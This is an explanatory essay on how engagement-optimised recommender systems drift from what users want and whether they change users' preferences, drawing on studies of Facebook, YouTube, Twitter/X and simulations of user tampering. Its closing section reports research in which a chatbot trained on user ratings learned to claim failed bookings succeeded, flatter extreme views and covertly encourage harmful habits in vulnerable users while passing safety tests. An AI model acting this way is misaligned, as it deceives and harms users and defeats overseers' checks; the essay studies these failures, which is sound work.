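For Reels, Facebook asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when Facebook's earlier rules identified a video as a match for someone's interests, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In tests on more than 10 million people, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

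The company also now uses information besides people's behaviour in the feed to choose what they see. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December of that year it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose posts and reels for them. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Facebook has let people add or remove interests in their own words through a chatbot prompt.

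## Why does a system built to raise engagement drift from what people want?

YouTube and Facebook both changed their objective to fix a known fault, then found new faults. Some were engineering mistakes, such as counting a one-character comment as 15 likes. But the two companies had different products and objectives and still ran into similar trouble, so there are probably more general causes. Researchers have proposed five, of which only the last depends on what the company wants: behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, a measure becomes less reliable once a company optimizes for it, experiments are too short, creators adapt, and companies that show restraint lose out in the market.

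### Doing and wanting

Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want. Amartya Sen criticised this idea in the 1970s because people also act out of duty or social convention, and someone who sees only the choice can't tell why they made it. People may also wish they had different preferences, as many smokers do.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, discusses feeds using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires people happen to have and the ones they endorse on reflection. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose the job to please her parents but really wants to paint. She turns up for work every day, so a system that learned from her behaviour would recommend more law.

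Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned this complaint into a mathematical model. The company in the model only wants to make its users happy, but it can only see what they do. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which share control as follows:

- The user sees items one after another. While the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average.
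- After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
- The time spent on each item could have gone to something else worth W.
- Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p. When it does, the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave.
- The reflective self foresees all this, and opens the app only if it expects to gain.

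A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, and the second until the impulsive self lets go. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", as in crisps. Here are three invented feeds, all with v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| | Original feed | More moreish feed | More interesting feed |
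|---|---|---|---|
| q (reflective self stays interested) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.929 |
| p (impulsive self wants another) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Items per session | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Net benefit to the user | 5 | 1 | 7 |

An A/B test would show the same 40% gain in session length for both new feeds, although one makes the user better off and the other removes most of the benefit. If the company keeps raising p, sessions grow to 15 items, and then the user stops using the app because the net benefit is negative once p exceeds 5/6. This could explain why some people who delete an app were among its heaviest users.

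The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. It defines what people want as what their reflective selves want, and assumes that people correctly predict how long they will stay. People who underestimate that time would keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

Users could try to teach the system what they really want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective self decides whether to start on something and whose impulsive self decides how long to continue. One example is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer who distracts them. Suppose the singer's songs keep them listening for 40 minutes and calm music for 16. A system that maximises listening will switch to calm music only if the person accepts the singer's songs less than 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 40 = 16.

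With each refusal, a person gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and that everyone else ends up with the feed that suits the algorithm. But even a small deliberate signal, such as an extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead people need to look. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that TikTok's "Not Interested" button usually worked better than skipping.

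### Pushing on the proxy

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. This became known as Goodhart's law. For example, if a school starts paying teachers according to exam marks, the marks may rise without students learning more.

Selection alone can cause the breakdown in a feed. Suppose the value of posts to readers is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a post's engagement score equals its value, except that one post in a hundred also starts an argument and gets 20 extra points. If a feed shows the top 10 of 1,000 posts, it will show the 10 that start arguments. Their average value is 5, the same as for posts chosen at random. This happens even though the score looks like an excellent proxy across all posts, where its correlation with value is 0.82.

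Real platforms filter much more heavily than that. Twitter's users wrote about 400 million posts a day, of which each user read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*.

There is some evidence that the most engaging posts are worse. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, many of whom had found that posts with higher predicted engagement scored lower on quality. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Facebook later published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts, and 60% to 80% of those posts failed basic checks, for example because they were unoriginal or came from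 an anonymous account.

Two studies, however, found more low-quality content in chronological feeds than in ranked ones. When researchers moved some Facebook users to a chronological feed in 2020, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. On Twitter, the rate of mildly abusive tweets was about 8% higher in chronological feeds. But the ranked feeds in both studies also demoted low-quality posts, so these results don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

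The relationship can also break down gradually, as engineers keep improving the system. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, suppose that moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v is 1.5 + p, and everything else stays as in the original feed:

| p | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 12.3 | 9.7 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.93 | 23.3 | 1 |

Longer sessions mean happier users, up to about 12 items. A company that checked at this stage would find that session length worked as a proxy, and its only mistake would be to keep relying on it later. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time may have followed this pattern, with real gains at first and less certain ones after years of small improvements.

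### What a two-week test misses

Companies rely on A/B tests to catch such problems, but the tests they use to decide whether to launch a change typically run for only one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

*Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post, quotes Facebook data scientists' account of a year-long test in which they sent some users only a few notifications, choosing the most relevant ones. At first these people used Facebook less, so a test of normal length would have favoured sending more notifications. Their usage slowly recovered, and after a year they were using Facebook more than people who got the usual number. The data scientists' explanation is that fewer interruptions made people more satisfied, and that habits take a long time to change.

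Facebook switched off some of its quality measures, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. The early result of YouTube's limits on tabloid-style videos also reversed.

These three cases became public partly because they are surprising, so they don't show how often early results reverse. Some effects are stable. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) describes a Facebook experiment in which hiding most ads raised use only slightly, by about as much after nineteen weeks as after six.

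A longer test would catch slow changes in one person's habits, but it could still miss changes in how people feel. Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes rarely shift well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. The effects may be tiny or the tests too weak. A company would need about 157,000 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary), and few users answer surveys.

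Harm to people outside the test is even harder to detect. If a feed makes someone ruder to colleagues, those colleagues may be in either group or not on the platform at all.

### Creators learn what pays

People who make posts also watch the numbers and adjust what they make, as BuzzFeed and the Polish parties did on Facebook. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan cites research on TikTok in which the top fifth of an account's videos got 76% of its views, and the most popular video got on average 64 times as many views as the median one. One hit can be worth more than months of ordinary work, so a creator who discovers what makes a hit will try to repeat it.

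Some of this is harmless. Narayanan suspects that very short videos did well on TikTok because people are more likely to finish them, which encouraged creators to make more. But the same essay cites evidence that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found a possible reason for that attention. People were about twice as likely to share posts about political opponents as posts about their own side, according to Cunningham and colleagues' summary.

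Creators can attract an audience without understanding it. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main method was to copy posts that had already got high engagement.

### What restraint costs

A company that noticed this drift might still find it expensive to correct. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. An advertising-funded service that loses 20% of its users' time loses about 20% of its revenue, unless it shows more ads or charges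 more for them.

Chronological feeds are a crude form of restraint. Participants in the workshop generally believed that ranking posts partly by quality brings people back more often in the long run, and there is evidence that surveys help too. The company therefore has its own reason to correct drift that makes users leave, but its interests conflict with theirs when they keep doing things they regret.

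It is less clear how much competition adds. Rivals do gain time when people can't use another service, as they did when TikTok briefly went offline. But when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues changed the ads that 1,810 Americans saw, they found that people shifted little time between Facebook and services such as X and Reddit. Hiding 82% of the ads raised time on Facebook by only 6%. Replacing people's ads with ones meant for somebody else eventually lowered it by 13%, so personalising ads more closely also increases the time people spend on Facebook.

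The researchers conclude that users tolerate ads far better than fees, and that advertising isn't exploiting them. But they hold the quality of the content constant, and the worry here is that advertising changes the content. A subscription wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since the company would still have to infer what its subscribers wanted from their behaviour.

### An audit of Twitter

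The most direct test of whether an engagement-ranked feed shows people what they want is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

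This design separates the algorithm's choices from the users' own choices about whom to follow. The researchers also registered their hypotheses in advance. The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium:

| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Tweet expresses anger | +0.47 |
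| Political tweet expresses anger | +0.75 |
| Tweet expresses hostility to the reader's opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Reader wants political tweets like it | −0.18 |

In an earlier version of the paper, 62% of the political tweets that the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's choices and 38% of the political tweets in the chronological feed. The algorithm increased both, though most of the anger was already present in the chronological feed.

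People did like the ranked tweets slightly more overall, so engagement has some value as a proxy for what they want. But the gain is tiny for an algorithm that, by Twitter's own tests, makes people spend more time on the site. Among political tweets, people preferred the latest ones to those the algorithm chose.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, choosing the ten that each person said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents hardly changed. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely fixed this, but the experiment had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so it provides little evidence about what a platform with millions could do.

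The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and they judged tweets in a survey, not while scrolling. The study could have missed part of the algorithm's effect. If people already write angrier tweets so that the algorithm will promote them, those tweets also appear in the chronological feed. People who felt worse about their opponents right after reading a tweet may not have felt that way for long.

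### Later tests on X

Nobody seems to have repeated this exact experiment since Twitter became X, but Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related question in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They collected feeds from 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values that each post expressed, such as tradition, caring or security. They then compared these with the values the users said they held.

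Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. That correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, they got −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the finding is solid for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

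They propose replies as the explanation. People's likes and reposts matched their values, but Democrats' replies didn't, probably because people often reply to argue. X's algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post could bring more similar posts.

This part of the evidence is thin because only 149 people supplied usable records of their own engagement, 961 actions in all. Replies made up about 7% of engagement, which suggests roughly 65 replies. The explanation can now be checked, because X's published weight for replies fell from 13.5 to 5.0 in August 2026, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). If replies were the cause, feeds should have moved closer to Democrats' values since then.

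*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange news feeds themselves. Their feeds were less like an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were. The feeds they arranged might show people a wider range of political views, unlike the feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' answers. But 30% of the people interviewed were independents, who have less reason to favour one party.

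### Functional misalignment

Lerman combines several of these causes into one account, called functional misalignment: a mismatch between the behaviour that algorithms are good at predicting and the goals that those predictions should serve. It is "functional" because the systems work as designed and nobody intended the harm. Lerman describes three mechanisms:

1. Algorithms learn mainly from quick, emotional reactions.
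2. Feedback loops make a small initial bias grow.
3. Across millions of users, the result is something that no individual chose, such as hostility between groups.

The second mechanism has good experimental support. In the MusicLab experiment, people chose songs by unknown artists from lists ranked by previous downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but these differed from group to group, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its popularity. Songs that happened to get early downloads rose near the top of the list, where their position brought them more downloads.

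It is less certain that quick reactions cause the drift. In Epstein's study, likes matched people's values even though they take a fraction of a second, while replies, which take more effort, matched them worst. Staff at the 2024 workshop said that high-effort actions such as long comments were among the best signs that someone would keep using a service. So an effortful reaction can predict retention and still lead the feed away from what the person values.

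Lerman also attributes political polarisation and poor mental health among teenagers to functional misalignment, but acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes the mental health problems. None of the experiments above tests these claims.

### Can people say what they want?

All these comparisons treat stated preferences (what people say they want when asked) as closer to the truth than behaviour. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, with good reason, because people may tell a researcher what sounds respectable. Someone who asks for documentaries but watches quiz shows may prefer quiz shows. Brown also accepts that people sometimes form a preference only when asked about it, as the lawyer might when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in the job.

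The objection is strongest against the study by Epstein and colleagues, which compared posts with people's general values. A person who cares most about kindness may still want to read about a war. Milli and colleagues asked about specific tweets, which makes idealized answers less likely. Their participants' answers weren't especially high-minded either, since they were happy to keep the hostile tweets about their opponents and mainly wanted fewer attacks on their own side.

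It is also hard to treat the reflective self as the wiser one. Earlier research on Facebook had suggested that ranking by engagement favours people of the reader's own race or religion, and that ranking by what readers say they want reduces this bias. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by what readers say they want increased political bias, so some of that bias seems to be deliberate.

Cunningham and colleagues report, however, that adding survey answers to the ranking can make people more likely to keep coming back. Even a believer in revealed preference should accept this as evidence that the answers aren't only for show, since ranking by insincere answers should give people feeds that they use less. But platforms have difficulty getting enough answers. Like YouTube, others fill the gaps with predictions, and one company at the workshop reported that these typically had a correlation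 of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers.

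## Can a recommender gain by changing its users?

Besides misreading what people want, a recommender system could change what they want, and so do better by its own measure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this idea prominent in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the main passage. Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks won't simply find posts that people like, but will learn to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He argues that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

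Researchers use the term "preference shift" for a change in what a user likes caused by what the system showed them. Few people doubt that media can cause such shifts. Russell makes the stronger claim that the algorithm causes them in order to get more clicks.

### An incentive, a method and a deed

Russell's passage combines three claims:

1. Changing users would raise the system's score, so an incentive exists.
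2. The method that trains the system can find this out.
3. Systems in use have found it out and act on it.

Each claim could be true without the next. Suppose a person clicks on 30% of gardening posts, whatever else they see. They click on only 20% of political posts at first, but every political post they see raises that figure by one percentage point, up to 60%. Over 100 posts, gardening alone brings 30 clicks and politics alone brings about 52. The incentive is there, but a myopic system, which optimises only the immediate response and ignores later effects, won't act on it. Gardening has the better chance at the start, so the system shows gardening every time. A system that plans 100 posts ahead would give up about half a click over the first ten posts and finish 22 clicks ahead. (The figures are invented.)

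The third claim is hard to check from outside because an extreme post may also get more clicks immediately. A myopic system would then show it too, and any change in the person's views would be a side effect. So a feed full of extreme posts isn't evidence that an algorithm is choosing posts to change users' preferences.

### A test with two numbers

The best-known study of the second claim is Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift means a change that a system causes in its own incoming data. The change can be good, as when a collision alarm reduces the number of collisions in its data by preventing them. A news recommender can cause such a shift either by changing what its readers like or by driving away readers whose behavior is hard to predict.

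The researchers wanted to know which training methods would use a shift of this kind to improve their scores, so they built a very simple problem:

1. In each round, the system guesses two random numbers, A and B. Both are zero on average, and the penalty is the square of each error.
2. The intended solution is to guess 0 for both.
3. There is a loophole. If the guess for B is above 0.5, A will be exactly 0 in the next round.

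Suppose A and B each normally have a variance of 1. Guessing 0 for both gives an average penalty of 2 points a round. Guessing just over 0.5 for B every time raises the average penalty on B from 1 to 1.25 but removes the penalty on A, so the total falls to 1.25.

Ordinary training did not exploit the loophole. After each round, it moves each guess in the direction that would have reduced that round's error. For B, this direction is towards 0 on average. The benefit for A comes a round later, so the correction never includes it.

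Krueger and colleagues then kept the same objective and changed only the training procedure, adding an outer loop that selects among systems while they train. They used population-based training, in which many copies of a system train side by side and the worst fifth are regularly replaced with duplicates of the best fifth. If one copy happens to guess 0.6 for B, its A is always 0, so it scores better than the others and the procedure duplicates it. The population comes to exploit the loophole even though no copy plans ahead. This happened often, especially with large populations and frequent selection.

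A second test offered a choice between an action with an immediate reward and one with a reward in the next round. The system had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Although it was set to ignore all future rewards, in 10 of 30 runs it still mostly chose the action with the delayed reward. The system tended to repeat its last action, so when it took the delayed-reward action, it had usually taken it in the previous round too, which made the current reward higher. This happened only with a specially chosen starting point; otherwise, the system always chose the immediate reward. Still, engineers can't be sure that a system will ignore future rewards just because they set it to.

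Companies have their own outer loop, since they run A/B tests and keep the versions that raise engagement. A version that happened to shift its test group's tastes in a profitable direction would have a better chance of launching, even if it only predicted the next click. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this, and a trial of a week or two would only pick up fast shifts. Trials are also a poor guide to slower shifts because most people are still on the old system, which is why Facebook's tests before its 2018 change couldn't show how publishers would adapt. The old system also shapes the data that future models learn from, according to *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025).

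### A remedy that failed in the news feed

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy, context swapping, which moves each copy to a different environment after every round. A copy that guesses 0.6 for B still incurs the extra penalty, but another copy gets the easy round that follows, so selection no longer favours the first copy. In both simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training.

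The researchers then simulated a news feed with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the feed raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers came back more often when the top article suited them. A small neural network learned to predict which article each reader would pick. With the outer loop, its accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster and further. Better predictions don't fully explain the extra change, because among networks that were right more than 60% of the time, those with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones without it.

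Context swapping made no real difference to these changes. It relies on the environments being interchangeable, but the twenty simulated readerships, identical at first, grew apart as each adapted to its feed. A network that suits one readership may therefore suit the next badly. Without the outer loop, swapping mainly made it harder for the networks to learn.

The simulated readers' interests changed because the researchers had programmed them to, as the researchers acknowledge. They found that the training procedure affects how much those interests change.

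### Showing people what they dislike

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examined systems that plan ahead. They use "user tampering" for a system's manipulation of people's opinions to get more engagement later, and they give an exact test for it. A system exploits user tampering if the same training, in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's preferences, would have produced a system that ever recommended something different.

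Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this on five simulated users, who each got 30 recommendations from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The most left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Drawing on studies of social media, they assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more attached to their own side. They capped the chance of a click at 75%.

If the system always shows this user left-wing posts, it gets 12 clicks on average. Suppose it first shows right-wing posts instead, and eight of them are enough to push the user to the cap (the eight is an invented number). Those eight posts bring 0.8 clicks on average and the 22 left-wing posts that follow bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

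The trained system learned a strategy of this kind. In the first quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing posts, although few got clicks. After that, it could get clicks with posts that matched the stronger views it had produced. It tampered with every user except the centrist.

The strategy is easy to recognise because it includes posts that are predicted to fail. It would be harder to spot on a real platform, since exploration also means showing people things they may not like. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning that provably finds the best strategy in a problem this small, but large platforms need approximate methods without that guarantee. The study therefore supports the claims that an incentive can exist and that a training method can find it, provided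 that people react to opposing views as Kasirzadeh and Evans assume.

### What would people have liked otherwise?

People's tastes change anyway, so a company that wanted to prevent harmful shifts would need a baseline to compare them with. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating how a person's preferences would have changed with a recommender that picks at random, which they call the natural shift.

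In their simulation, each person's preference is a direction on a circle, like a compass bearing, and so is each item. An item is worth more to a person the more closely the two directions match. If both are arrows of length 1, the value is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. At each step:

1. The system offers the person a selection of items.
2. The person picks one, usually one that they value highly.
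3. The person's preference moves a little towards whatever will be easier to satisfy, given what they expect the system to offer.

Everyone started with a preference near 130 degrees. The researchers also made people's choices less random around 80 and 270 degrees, so the system could get more engagement from anyone whose preference moved there.

Carroll and colleagues scored each system's recommendations by people's preferences at the time, by their initial preferences and by their natural ones. For example, if someone drifts from 130 to 270 degrees and then watches an item at 270, it is worth 1 to them now. By their initial preference it would have been worth −0.77. The totals were:

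| System | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows ordinary engagement, which was highest for the system that planned ahead with no penalty. That system's recommendations were worth about nothing by the preferences people started with. The penalty adds the other two scores to the objective, so their rise is unsurprising. The loss of engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but 5.28 is 30% less than 7.49, and few companies would willingly give that up.

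A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from past choices. The network correctly ranked systems that planned ahead with and without the penalty, but it overestimated the scores of the harmful one. For a system trained without the penalty on simulated users, it estimated the three scores at 7.17 in total, when the true figure was 3.36. A company could use a check like this before a launch, but the check might badly underestimate the damage.

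The baseline is debatable too, because a random feed also influences people. Someone who watched one for a year might develop tastes they would never have developed alone. The researchers add that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would manipulate people, and that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell, who co-wrote the paper, is much more cautious here than in his book.

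### Drift without planning

In the table, the myopic system without a penalty also moved people away from where they started. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, had already explained how this can happen. They modelled a person's interest in a topic as a number that goes up a little when the person clicks on it and down by the same amount when they see it and don't click. The chance of a click is

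1/(1 + e^(−interest)).

At an interest of 0, the chance of a click is 50%, so increases and decreases in interest balance out. At an interest of 1, the chance is 73%. If each click raises interest by 0.01 and each showing without a click lowers it by 0.01, interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per showing (0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01), which makes the next click more likely. At −1, interest falls at the same rate. Jiang and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, interest in a topic that keeps appearing will eventually become extreme.

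The recommender system only affects how fast interests become extreme. In the simulation, a system that knew people's current interests perfectly and always showed the top five topics drove interests to extremes faster than systems that had to learn through exploration. Random recommendations were the slowest, but even they eventually led to extremes. More exploration usually slows the process, though it can also speed it up by uncovering the topics most likely to take hold. In the gardening example above, eleven exploratory posts about politics would raise the click rate to 31%, after which even a myopic system would show politics every time. The most reliable remedy was a steady supply of new items, so that no single item has to appear repeatedly.

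These results depend on the assumption that people never get bored. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, make nearly the opposite assumption, that people are drawn back to the opinion they started with. Without the influence of friends, someone who always clicks has

new opinion = α × original opinion + β × previous opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommended opinion.

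If α = 0.5, β = 0.3, the original opinion is 0, and the system always recommends 1, the person's opinion rises to 0.29 and stays there. If the person stops clicking, it drops by more than 60% at each step until it is back near 0. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh study people who click less when they notice that they have drifted too far. Such people can limit the drift, even though friends who keep clicking still influence them.

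The same feed leads to unlimited drift in one model and to a modest, reversible shift in the other. The results differ only because the researchers made different assumptions about people, and more simulations can't settle which assumption is right.

### How far ahead do real systems plan?

The person who asked the forum question accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people, but doubted that any did so yet. They argued that making someone more predictable is hard, and that the gain would probably be hard to detect among random variation and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. They also distinguished changing a preference from supplying information. Someone who discovers a channel through YouTube and watches all of it may have liked that sort of thing all along. Vendrov and Nixon, who had called for more work on aligning recommender systems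 with people's interests, added a note to their essay in October 2021 conceding that evidence of concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

Most large systems seem to be short-sighted. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) write that these systems mostly optimise immediate feedback and that reinforcement learning "remains scarce" at that scale. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev and colleagues, July 2026) makes much the same point, and adds that some well-known systems that do use reinforcement learning, such as OneRec, learn to agree with an existing ranking model rather than optimise long-term reward.

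A growing number of systems are exceptions. YouTube's REINFORCE system counted several hours of later viewing. Someone replying to the forum question pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2023) reports a test at Meta on a system that handles billions of impressions a day. The method favoured recommendations that lead to more engagement later, and it beat the existing system on long-term engagement. Such a method credits a recommendation for later engagement whether the recommendation satisfied an existing taste or created a new one.

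Ben Ayed and colleagues, who work at Pinterest, tested their own system on a video platform. The number of videos people watched for more than 10 seconds rose by 15.81%, and sessions with at least 10 interactions became 4.71% deeper. But the system had little opportunity to learn manipulation, because it trained in a simulator built from the existing recommendation model. In that simulator, a person's recent actions change during a session, but the numbers that represent their general interests stay the same, so the system could learn which videos go well after one another but not how to give someone a lasting new interest.

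How far ahead a system plans also limits what it can gain by changing its users. Matveev and colleagues' music recommender treats each listening session separately and counts each track 10% less than the one before. A like ten tracks from now is worth 35% of a like now, and one fifty tracks from now is worth 0.5%. Such a system might learn to put someone in the mood for dance music, but it gains nothing from turning them into a dance fan over a month.

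However, short horizons are less reassuring than they seem. They rule out long-term plans to change a user, but they don't prevent the unplanned drift that Jiang's team described, and an outer loop can favour shifts that the system itself isn't optimising for.

### What field experiments have measured

A few recent experiments with real users address this question more directly. The most relevant paper, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender system learned from the new behaviour. It then gave people a different mix of content, and they remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The researchers also examined how the effect varied across users and content categories, and concluded that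 persuasion or novelty alone couldn't explain it.

This is good evidence that a brief change in behaviour can become lasting once a recommender system has learned from it. It isn't evidence that the system tampered with its users, because the platform's staff started the change and the algorithm only adapted to it. The users may not have changed much. The researchers suggest that campaigns like this could uncover "latent preferences", tastes that people already had but the system hadn't detected.

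*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a much larger test at Netflix. For five weeks, eight groups of about a million users each saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of some others. The test measures how far recommendations redirect viewing. To detect a change in preferences, researchers would also have to stop the extra recommendations and check whether people kept choosing that category.

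Supporting Russell's third claim would also require evidence that the system recommended those shows because of the shift and not because people were already likely to watch them. Platforms could look for this evidence by comparing a planning system with a myopic one and examining the recommendations that only the planning system makes. None of these experiments does so.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

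Chatbots raise the same problem more directly, because companies can train them on users' reactions to what they say. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst.

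Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings for bad news. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. When people asked about politics, it agreed with them, however extreme their views.

The best-known result comes from simulated conversations like those with a therapist. The researchers made some users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users gave good ratings when it encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. The rest were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations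 could easily miss this. The manipulative chatbots also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Adding safety examples throughout training did little to reduce the manipulation, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

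In most of these cases, the chatbot exploited a weakness the user already had. One set of conversations came closer to Russell's idea, because the chatbot got better ratings by changing what its users did. The users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. The therapy conversations also made the chatbot's task easier than it would be in life, because the background information was written to imply that a user was gullible or independent. Real users reveal such traits less clearly, though they may do so over months of conversation.

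Six months later, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that, among other changes, it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Small A/B tests before the launch had given favourable results. The episode confirms that ratings from real users can push a widely used chatbot towards flattery, though it doesn't show that the model had learned to pick out vulnerable people.

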